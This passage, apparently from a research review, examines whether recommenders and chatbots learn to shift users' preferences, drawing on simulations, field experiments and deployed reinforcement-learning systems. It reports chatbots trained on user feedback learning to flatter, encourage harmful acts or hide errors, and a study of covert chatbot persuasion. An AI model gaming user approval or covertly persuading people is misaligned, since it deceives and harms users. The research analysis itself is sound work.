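| Setting | Who determines the user's response | Where the harmful choice comes from | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News simulation | Researchers' equations | A menu of ten article types | At later visits |
| Voter experiment | Researchers' click probabilities and polarisation rule | A menu of three sources | Later in a session of 30 posts |
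| Circle simulation | Researchers' equations, based on an economic theory | A menu of six slates | Later in a session of ten steps |
| Therapy-talk, political-questions | A language model, told what the user likes | The chatbot's own wording | In the rating of that reply |
| Booking-assistance | A language model that cannot see the error | The chatbot's own wording, after an error that the researchers arranged | In the rating of that reply |
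| Action-advice | A language model, in a set-up where harmful actions feel good | The chatbot's own wording | Partly in later ratings |
| Meta's assistant | Real users | The chatbot's own wording | In the reaction to that reply |

The chatbot experiments simulate users with language models, which can respond to text that the equations in the recommender simulations could not handle. But the researchers still decide what these users reward. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to reliably feel good to users, and argue that it is enough if a small minority of real users reward them. Eshuijs and colleagues found low agreement between their simulated ratings and those of a second language model, so the ratings depend on the choice of model. Meta's hearts avoid this problem because they come from real users, and the predicted rate of hearts had a correlation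 of 0.95 with the real rate across ten earlier versions of the assistant.

The harmful option is also less artificial than in the voter experiment. Nobody gave the therapy chatbot a reply that encourages theft, and its earlier safety training made such replies rare. The researchers did build in the demand for those replies, as well as the booking errors. In Meta's case, researchers built in neither, and the unwanted behaviour that emerged was much milder.

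The largest difference from the recommender simulations is how far ahead the training counts reward. In the circle simulation, the myopic recommender moved users far less than the long-horizon one. In therapy-talk and political-questions there is no later reward, yet harm emerged. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Remedies designed for recommenders, such as myopic training or a frozen model of the user, would therefore do little here, because a gameable user approves of the harmful reply even when frozen.

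In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed the update's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should penalise flattery that users come to regret, just as a longer horizon penalises clickbait. But by Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, it would also reward a chatbot for making its users easier to satisfy, which training on single replies does not do.

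## Do real people's preferences move as the simulated users' do?

The simulated users' preferences change according to rules the researchers wrote. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, users become more interested in any topic that takes the top position. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's voter experiment, posts from the other side make partisans favour their own side more. In Carroll and colleagues' circle simulation, tastes drift towards whatever the feed makes convenient. Field experiments provide evidence on all three rules, but most concern politics and few measure tastes directly. They usually measure what people read or what opinions they report.

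### Interest in whatever is shown

The closest psychological finding to the news simulation's rule is the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) pooled the laboratory studies in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* and found that liking rises at first and then falls with further exposure, but the simulation includes only the rise.

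There is good field evidence that people read what a feed shows them. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) recruited American Facebook users in early 2018 and randomly invited some to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and others to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one. Facebook's algorithm then decided which of the outlets' posts they saw. Over the next two weeks, the gap between the two invited groups in the slant of the news sites they visited was 14% of the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group. People visited the new outlets' sites even when the outlets did not match their politics.

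So people consume more of what they are shown, at least for a while. The simulation goes further by assuming that seeing an item makes a person want more like it. Levy's result doesn't establish this, because the new posts could keep appearing in people's feeds throughout the study. A cleaner test would be to remove the outlets from the feed and see whether people looked for them.

Experiments on shopping and entertainment differ on whether recommendations broaden or narrow people's choices. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) cites some in which recommendations led individuals to explore more while concentrating total demand on fewer items, and others in which recommendations narrowed people's choices or reduced the variety of what they listened to. In the news simulation, accurate recommendations can only narrow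 tastes.

### Opposing posts and hardened opinions

The best-known evidence for the voter experiment's rule comes from Twitter. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. Participants did not know in advance what it would retweet. The researchers used weekly quizzes, with further payments, to check whether participants were paying attention. The outcome was the average answer to ten policy questions on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

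Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points (0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than those who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the simulation, left-wing and right-wing users react the same way, but the experiment found a clear reaction only among Republicans.

Bail and colleagues also report that the effect on Republicans grew with attention, reaching 0.60 points for those who answered every quiz question correctly. This apparent dose–response relationship comes mostly from the method. The estimate for attentive participants assumes that the offer had no effect on anyone else, so it divides the effect on the whole group by the share who were attentive. A stricter definition of attention therefore gives a larger estimate, whether or not attention mattered. Of the 316 Republicans who received the offer,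 121 (38%) answered some but not all questions correctly, and dividing the whole-group effect of 0.12 by 38% gives 0.31, the figure reported for them. Only 53 answered every question correctly, and the same division gives about 0.7, a little above the reported 0.60.

Even the largest estimate implies far slower change than the simulation's rule. At the rule's average strength, five or six right-wing posts make a moderate-left user as likely to click on left-wing posts as a strong-left user was at the start. The simulation has four such steps between strong left and strong right, so each corresponds to about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. The bots sent about 720 messages in a month, and the most attentive Republicans moved 0.60 points. At that pace, one step would take around 1,800 messages, about 300 times as many as in the simulation. The comparison is crude because it sets clicks against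 policy opinions, and participants surely skipped many of the messages. If they read one in ten, the simulated users would still change about 30 times too fast.

Most later experiments have not found hardening. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, designed their experiment so that hardening should appear if it existed. Every other day for 12 days, 639 people read an article from an extreme site on the other political side, such as Breitbart for liberals or Mother Jones for conservatives, and wrote down their reaction. Another 319 people served as controls. The readers' views on five issues did not become more extreme, even among those with strong political identities. Hostility towards people with different views rose slightly on some issues, but this disappeared after correction for the number of comparisons.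 As the researchers acknowledge, six articles is a much smaller dose than a month of tweets.

Levy's participants had two months, and the group was much larger, with 17,635 people taking the final survey. Their political opinions did not shift detectably, but their feelings towards the parties moved slightly, in the opposite direction from the simulation's rule. The gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller, on a scale of 0 to 100, among those offered opposing outlets than among those offered outlets on their own side. Among Americans as a whole, that gap grew by between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016.

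Casas and colleagues also cite evidence of hardening, including an experiment in which people with strong views became more extreme after watching clips from the opposing television channel. The source may matter. Bail and colleagues used messages from prominent partisans and suggest that part of the backlash may have been against elites, though they could not identify the mechanism. Levy used ordinary news pages. It seems wrong to say that every opposing post hardens every partisan's views, but this could happen with some people and some messengers.

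### Tastes and convenience

The circle simulation's rule has had the least testing on people. The closest laboratory equivalent is an old experiment in which people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one down, as if people had adjusted their tastes to suit their choice. Chen and Risen (2010) showed in *How choice affects and reflects preferences* that this pattern would appear even if choosing had no effect on preferences, because the first ratings are imprecise and the choice partly reveals preferences that those ratings didn't capture. Later experiments that corrected for this still found some change, but they tested one choice between two items, not a feed that leads someone all the way round a circle of tastes.

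Changes to real feeds provide an indirect test. If people adapt their views to what their feed makes easy to find, then showing them less material they agree with should shift those views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment run with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. The researchers cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitude changed measurably, including ideological extremity and hostility to the other party. An opinion about a candidate may be harder to change than a taste for a kind of article, so this is only moderate evidence against the rule.

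### Changing the feeds of real users

Four other experiments changed the ranking or the recommendations themselves. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023), also working with Meta in 2020, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025) built an imitation of YouTube with real videos and made its recommendations either balanced or politically slanted. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025) used a browser extension to re-rank X without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid X users to use either the algorithmic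 or the chronological feed.

| Experiment | People | Length | Change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook* | 23,377 | Three months | A third less like-minded content | None measurable |
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | Posts in order of time | None significant |
| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 | One viewing session | Slanted video recommendations | Limited, no consistent pattern |
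| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Ten days | More or fewer posts with partisan hostility | About 2 points out of 100 in feelings towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 5,000 | Seven weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | On: more conservative on some issues. Off: no comparable effect |

Large, blunt changes to Facebook had little effect over three months, while a small change to X, aimed at one kind of hostile post, shifted users' feelings in ten days. A recommender that had learned which posts influence people would be more like the X change. But the X experiment measured feelings towards opponents, not whether users became more profitable to serve.

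Gauthier and colleagues' result is the best evidence that a feed can have a lasting effect on users. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they had added earlier, which may be why switching it off did not reverse the effect. The simulations lack this mechanism because their users cannot choose whom to follow. Neither switch changed how hostile people were towards the other party.

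The 2020 studies also took place in the final weeks of a presidential campaign and after it, when most people had already made up their minds. Others have disputed how far the findings apply to ordinary times and to the ordinary algorithm.

### More extreme clicks from people who have not changed

A 2025 experiment shows that an audience can come to read more extreme material without anyone's tastes changing. In the experiment, reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026), Americans saw lists of ten news items about a single event, two from each of five political positions. For each of four topics, participants clicked on one item, read it, and reported whether they would like or share it.

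A first group of 432 people saw randomly ordered lists. They clicked on items with their own political label more often than chance would predict, and an item was about 9% more likely to get a click than the one below it. About half of those at the political extremes would have liked or shared what they read, compared with 30 to 40% of moderates and centrists.

The second group, of 1,534 people, saw lists whose order depended on earlier participants. In the neutral version, each click added one point to an item's popularity and everyone saw the same ranking. In the other version, a like or share added a further 100 points, and each person's ranking used only the behaviour of their own camp (left, centre or right). Clicks on extreme items from a person's own side rose by about 20%, and clicks on centrist items fell by 15 to 20%. Far-right items averaged position 7.7 in the neutral version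 and 3.2 for right-leaning participants in the other. Given the measured preference for higher positions, that difference alone makes an item nearly 50% more likely to be clicked.

Nobody's opinions had time to change, since each person saw one list per topic. The most active users pushed up the items they liked, and less extreme people then clicked on what was near the top. The ranking did no planning and just kept a count. Someone who saw only the clicks could easily conclude that the system had radicalised its users. The statistical evidence is somewhat thin, with only three separate rankings for each topic and version. The design also does not separate the effect of personalisation from that of rewarding likes, though personalisation mattered more in the accompanying simulations.

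The first group's clicks also bear on Russell's suggestion that people with extreme views are easier to predict. Centrists were the most predictable in this experiment, choosing items with their own label about twice as often as chance, compared with about one and a half times for people on the extremes. Extreme users did react more, so a system rewarded for likes and shares would have an incentive to increase their number, but a system rewarded for clicks would not, at least on these figures.

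In the voter experiment, the simulated recommender has to give up clicks to polarise users, but evidence from X complicates this. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* describes research on 715 American X users, led by Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein, which found that the algorithmic feed tended to promote posts that conflicted with users' stated values. People liked and reposted what they agreed with but often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the researchers think the algorithm may count these replies as interest. If so, even a myopic system would show opposing posts.

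### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested deliberate, hidden influence, whereas the experiments above changed feeds that nobody had designed to persuade. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots for eight weeks. The first argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing this. The second and third were ordinary chatbots, but people assigned to the third had one openly persuasive conversation afterward.

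The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because they put people into persuasive conversations they would not have sought.

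The size of the second figure fits other work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems beat elite debaters, including four world champions, at changing people's views on social and political issues. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the margin at about 5 points and argues that nothing comparable has appeared outside such studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects it will be harder to turn this ability into real influence. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that distinction, the weak covert arm is closer to what the simulated recommenders do.

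The chatbot experiment is still an imperfect analogue of a recommender. The chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, whereas a recommender chooses what comes next and can return to a subject repeatedly. The chatbot also followed fixed instructions and was not trained on whether its arguments worked, so it could not learn which approaches succeed with which people, unlike the learner in the voter experiment, which did this with its centrist and left-wing test posts. The chatbot experiment also covered only one policy, and views on an economic question may be harder or easier to shift than a taste in videos.

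### Small averages and long horizons

Those who think the incentive matters in practice can reply that a small average effect may hide large effects on a few people. An average shift of 1 percentage point could mean that one person in a hundred changed sides and nobody else moved. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice, and a recommender could in principle do the same with the 1% who are easy to move. Field experiments, by contrast, usually give everyone in a group the same treatment. Casas and colleagues looked for larger effects among people with strong political identities and found none, but nobody knows in advance which trait identifies the people who are easy to move.

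A second reply is that experiments altering a few thousand feeds leave the supply of posts as it was. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), which compared X's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one, lists the unchanged supply among its limitations. It adds that the short-term changes it found in how people saw their own and the opposing group may not persist. A change in supply would be a real effect of recommenders on society, but hardly a dependable way for any single learner to raise its own later reward.

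The possibility that shifts in preferences add up over time is harder to dismiss. In the voter experiment, showing a right-wing post to a strong-left user loses the recommender 0.3 of a click, and at the simulation's average rate of polarisation it takes 14 later left-wing posts to make up for that loss. If real people's preferences move 300 times more slowly, as the rough comparison with the Twitter experiment suggested, it would take about 4,000 posts.

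A heavy user may scroll past 4,000 posts in a few weeks, so a shift of that size could in theory be worthwhile for the system if it lasted that long. After openly persuasive chatbot conversations, about half the effect remained a month later in Britain and a third in the United States, according to the Cornell researcher David Rand in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The learner would also have to look far enough ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ to 0.999, so all later posts together, however many there are, count for no more than about 1,000 immediate ones. With real users moving at the slower pace, their learner would lose by tampering.

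The calculation depends on the 0.3 of a click as much as on the speed. If opposing posts draw as much engagement as agreeable ones, as the replies on X suggest they sometimes do, the platform gives up no engagement by showing them, and even a small shift that makes users more active is a gain. No field experiment has yet measured both the engagement a platform gives up today and the engagement it later gets back from users whose preferences it has changed.

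## Do deployed recommenders learn as the simulated ones did?

Platforms can track a user's engagement for months. Several companies now train their recommenders on these delayed results and have published the gains. Their systems could still fail to learn the strategies that the simulated recommenders learned, because real users seem to change slowly and for many reasons besides the feed.

### What a real system would need

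A system can learn to gain from influencing users only if its training signal lasts until the gain arrives. The rough estimate from Twitter put that point at about 4,000 posts after each opposing one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the average user of one large Chinese short-video app receives about 400 videos a day. At that rate, the gain would take about ten days to arrive, so a training signal that stops at the end of the session would include the loss but not the gain.

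The system also has to try an influencing sequence often enough to detect its effect. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that cannot experiment on users and learns only from sequences that an earlier policy produced. To correct for this, training weights each logged sequence by the probability that the new policy would make the same series of choices, divided by the probability that the old one would. Suppose influence takes seven unwelcome posts in a row, and the old policy showed such a post one time in ten. The sequence would appear about once in ten million sessions of seven posts, with a weight of up to ten million. Even a billion sessions would contain only about 100 examples. Methods that estimate the value of each state, such as Q-learning, can piece the effect together from shorter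 fragments, but only if the state records how the user has changed.

YouTube's engineers met a simpler version of this problem. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender that chooses among millions of videos and was trained on logs from several earlier policies. In one of the paper's simulations, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. The uncorrected learner settles on the middle items because it sees the best ones too rarely, while the corrected learner finds the best item. Chen and colleagues also report that exploration is valuable on the live service.

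People's behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to recommendations. During an election campaign, someone may click on more political posts regardless of what their feed showed last week, and a learner that compares clicks before and after its recommendations would count the increase as their effect. A platform can separate the two causes by randomising what people see, but randomising weeks of a feed reduces engagement far more than randomising one item.

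### How far ahead published systems look

The system in the literature that comes closest to the simulated long-horizon recommenders is YouTube's SlateQ, which *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) introduced. YouTube's existing ranker scored videos partly by the immediate engagement it expected from them. In the test version, engineers replaced this score with an estimate of total engagement over the following days, and kept the same network design and inputs. They capped the period at N days, without disclosing N. Because people visit at irregular times, they discounted later engagement by elapsed time:

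γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times of two visits and c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.9 and c one day, engagement a week later would count for 48% of its value. Over three weeks, users' sessions had more engagement time with this version than with the myopic one.

The SlateQ engineers had first tested the method on simulated users whose interests shift as they consume items. They wanted the recommender to weigh immediate engagement against nudging users towards topics with better content, so their simulation rewarded changing users' interests, much as the manipulation experiments did. The best long-horizon version scored 5% higher than the myopic one. Some of that gain came from better items, which lengthened sessions, and the results do not show how much came from changed interests. The live test measured only engagement.

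Later systems are trained on outcomes over different lengths of time. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a video recommender trained to maximise reward within a session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, trained on the long-run value of each pairing of a viewer with a creator. Two other papers describe systems at Pinterest, where people save images to return to. The system in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) was trained on whether users come back to saved items, and the one in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) was trained on what happens in the rest of the session.

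| System | What training rewards | Live test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlateQ (YouTube) | Engagement over N days | Three weeks | More engagement time per session |
| RecoMind | Engagement within a session | 40 million users | Videos watched +8.85%, watches of at least 10 seconds +15.81% |
| Kuaishou's short-video feed | Long-run value of viewer–creator pairs | Two months, 20% of users | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
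| Pinterest, saved items | Return to a saved item on the same day or within seven days | Two months, about 12 million users per group | Clicks on revisited items +0.95% to +1.42% |
| Pinterest, rest of session | Later downloads and screenshots, discounted | Three to four weeks, 1.5% of traffic | Successful sessions +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |

The gains are largest for behavior within a session and smallest for whether people come back the following week. Each company used its own baseline, so the figures are not directly comparable. They do fit Wang, Ryzner and colleagues' explanation that retention is hard to train on because return visits are rare, come late, and are difficult to trace to any one recommendation.

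Wang, Ryzner and colleagues looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later return. They studied people who had barely used Pinterest for two weeks, about 4% of whom then became regular users. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change, while browsing widely but shallowly did not. They acknowledge that part of this evidence is observational. Someone about to redecorate a kitchen will save more pictures and return more often, whatever Pinterest recommends. A system trained on saves might therefore find items that attract people who are already keen, without learning how to increase anyone's interest.

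They also built a reward that doubles an item's training weight if the user engaged with it and it is unlike anything in the user's established interests. In the live test, the share of weekly users who used the platform in two or more ways rose by 0.18%. The reward is meant to broaden what people do on the platform, but the training credits only the engagement with the new item, not any later benefit from the new interest. The measure cannot distinguish an interest the person already had from one that the recommendation created.

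None of the gains in the table measures a change in preferences. Kuaishou's engineers attribute theirs to stronger relationships between viewers and creators, which may amount to a change in what viewers want. The same method raised revenue by 38.64% on the company's live-streaming feed, where they optimised for revenue. But revenue, viewing time and retention would also rise if the system only introduced people to creators who suited their existing tastes.

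Researchers also disagree about how common reinforcement learning recommenders are. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls reinforcement learning methods "largely experimental" and not yet widely deployed. YouTube's engineers, however, describe the production ranker on its video watch page as a reinforcement learning model with a reward based on whole sessions. Both can be right if only a few very large platforms use the method.

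### Live tests as an outer loop

A/B tests could act as an outer loop for a ranker with a short horizon, as Russell suggested in an endnote. Companies do select systems this way. At YouTube, Chen and colleagues tested each new stage of the REINFORCE system against the previous one. At Pinterest, engineers set weights outside the ranker to combine its predictions, aiming to improve retention without losing immediate engagement.

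Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, automated much of this process at YouTube. They describe it as two nested problems:

θ*(Φ) = the network weights that minimise the training loss under configuration Φ

Φ* = the configuration whose trained network scores highest on the company's main metrics

The configuration covers the training algorithm, the network's structure and the reward. One agent, running Google's language model Gemini, proposes changes and scores them on logged data. A second agent picks the most promising ones, tests them on live users and drops those that fail. Engineers supply the initial ideas and review the results. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems. *CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that keeps intervening in a deployed recommender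 and adapts to the measured effects.

Wang, Wu and colleagues make no argument about manipulation, and their process differs from PBT. PBT copies a trained network along with any behaviour it has acquired. The YouTube agents select a configuration and train a network with it, so a behaviour spreads only if the configuration tends to produce it. In the news simulation, PBT compared networks every ten steps, whereas a live test takes days or weeks to produce results. But the YouTube agents can also rewrite the reward, which PBT did not change. If a new reward made users easier to engage during a test, the agents would have reason to keep it, even if nobody had intended that effect.

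The length of the test then sets the horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version loses 1% of engagement every day by showing posts that slowly change its users, and that each day's influence adds 0.1% to engagement on every later day. After T days its total gain, in percentage points of a day's engagement, is

−T + 0.1 × T(T − 1)/2

This is zero at 21 days. The version would fail a two-week test, but in a two-month test it would be almost 2% ahead on average. Operators could prevent this by moving users between versions every day, a form of context swapping, but then they couldn't tell which version had brought a user back the following week.

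The published results cannot show whether any selection of this kind has taken place. The YouTube agents found two changes to the reward that each raised the main site-wide metric by 0.05%. Either slightly better recommendations or a slight change in users could produce a gain of that size.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A field experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how a recommender's learning can extend the effects of a small change. For a campaign from 29 April to 6 May 2022, a Chinese short-video app asked 28 celebrities to record videos urging viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the app raised these videos' ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

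About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Their total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks, and their night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The campaign had no effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control.

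Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The app had been showing some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and the reminders produced the missing data. After the campaign, the first group's feeds contained larger shares of games, anime and sport and smaller shares of news, cars and books. Games, anime and sport tend to appear alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of people who like celebrity videos. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost all categories, which is consistent with the app matching videos to users better.

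Luo and colleagues inferred the change in the recommender from the feeds and did not observe the model itself. Some details fit their explanation poorly. Celebrity entertainment, the category closest to the reminders, gained less than games or anime. They argue that the effect was largest for people who had been seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. People may also watch different things at 2 a.m., so more late-night use could change the mix of videos without the system learning anything new about them. The persistence is harder to explain without some learning, although a lasting habit of staying up could account for part of it.

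Even if Luo and colleagues' explanation is right, the experiment does not show that the recommender acted on an incentive. The platform's staff chose to promote the reminders, and the recommender learned from the feedback. The experiment did not test whether the recommender would have made such a change itself to increase later engagement. By their account, the campaign also uncovered an interest people already had rather than changing their tastes.

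This makes long-term results from live tests harder to interpret. If users behave differently weeks after a test, either their tastes have changed or the system has new data about them. A company could separate the two by showing both groups the same unpersonalised list and comparing what they choose. Live tests can also understate effects, because a recommender that learns from everyone's data applies some of what it learns from one group to the other. Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds for this reason.

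### Simulated users checked against real ones

Better simulated users could let researchers test for manipulation without exposing real people to it, if the simulated users change as real people do. The most convincing check against reality is still the YouTube Music sign-up simulator of Hsu and colleagues. They simulated 200,000 new users choosing artists under a method that was not used to train the simulator, and predicted a 1.36% rise in the number of artists selected. After launch, the rise was 1.17%. A live experiment with 134,000 people had measured a 0.76% fall, with a wide margin of error. The simulator later ranked three settings correctly by the number of artists selected, but not by the number shown.

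Hsu and colleagues attribute this success partly to the new method's similarity to earlier ones. A recommender that had learned to shift people's tastes would be the hardest to judge, as with Carroll and colleagues' forecaster. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how far a new policy departs from those in the training data before trusting the simulation.

Simulators that use language models have now been trained on real behaviour too. In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) took records from eight areas, including films, books and news, and turned each into a short text with a user's profile, history and a list of items. The model has to pick the item the user chose. Training on these records improved a small model's accuracy considerably, though larger models without this training still did better on news. Most public datasets do not record which items people saw and passed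 over, so Wei and colleagues had to fill in many of the lists themselves.

This tests whether a simulator can predict one choice from a given history, but not whether it can predict how a recommendation changes the next choice. A simulator could do well at the first task and badly at the second. In real records, people who have watched many action films mostly did so because they liked them, so a model trained on these records learns that a history full of action films predicts choosing another. If a simulated recommender then fills a user's history with action films, the model may treat the user as a fan, even if a real person would have grown bored. The film fans in SimUSER rated action and horror higher after seeing little else, possibly for a similar reason.

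Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, modelled compulsive use instead of changing tastes. Their simulated users learn by reinforcement, and a parameter, β, sets how much they rely on planning versus habit. The study ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, with bandits as the recommenders. When a recommender maximised engagement and most content was addictive, users mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards too often. When most content was not addictive, they gradually left the platform. Adding a second module, rewarded when users stay away and penalised when sessions run long, reduced the compulsive behaviour. It worked best when both modules learned from every interaction.

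The simulation shows that a myopic recommender can be harmful if its users form habits. But the researchers decided how addictive the content was and gave a short visit a 50% chance of turning into a long one. They used no real data and acknowledge that their simulated users are simplified.

The sleep-reminder campaign would be a harder test for any of these simulators. Researchers could train a simulator on the app's logs from before the campaign, add the same bonus to the reminders, and check whether it reproduces the eight weeks of extra night-time use. To pass, the simulator would have to model both how the recommender learns and how people respond.
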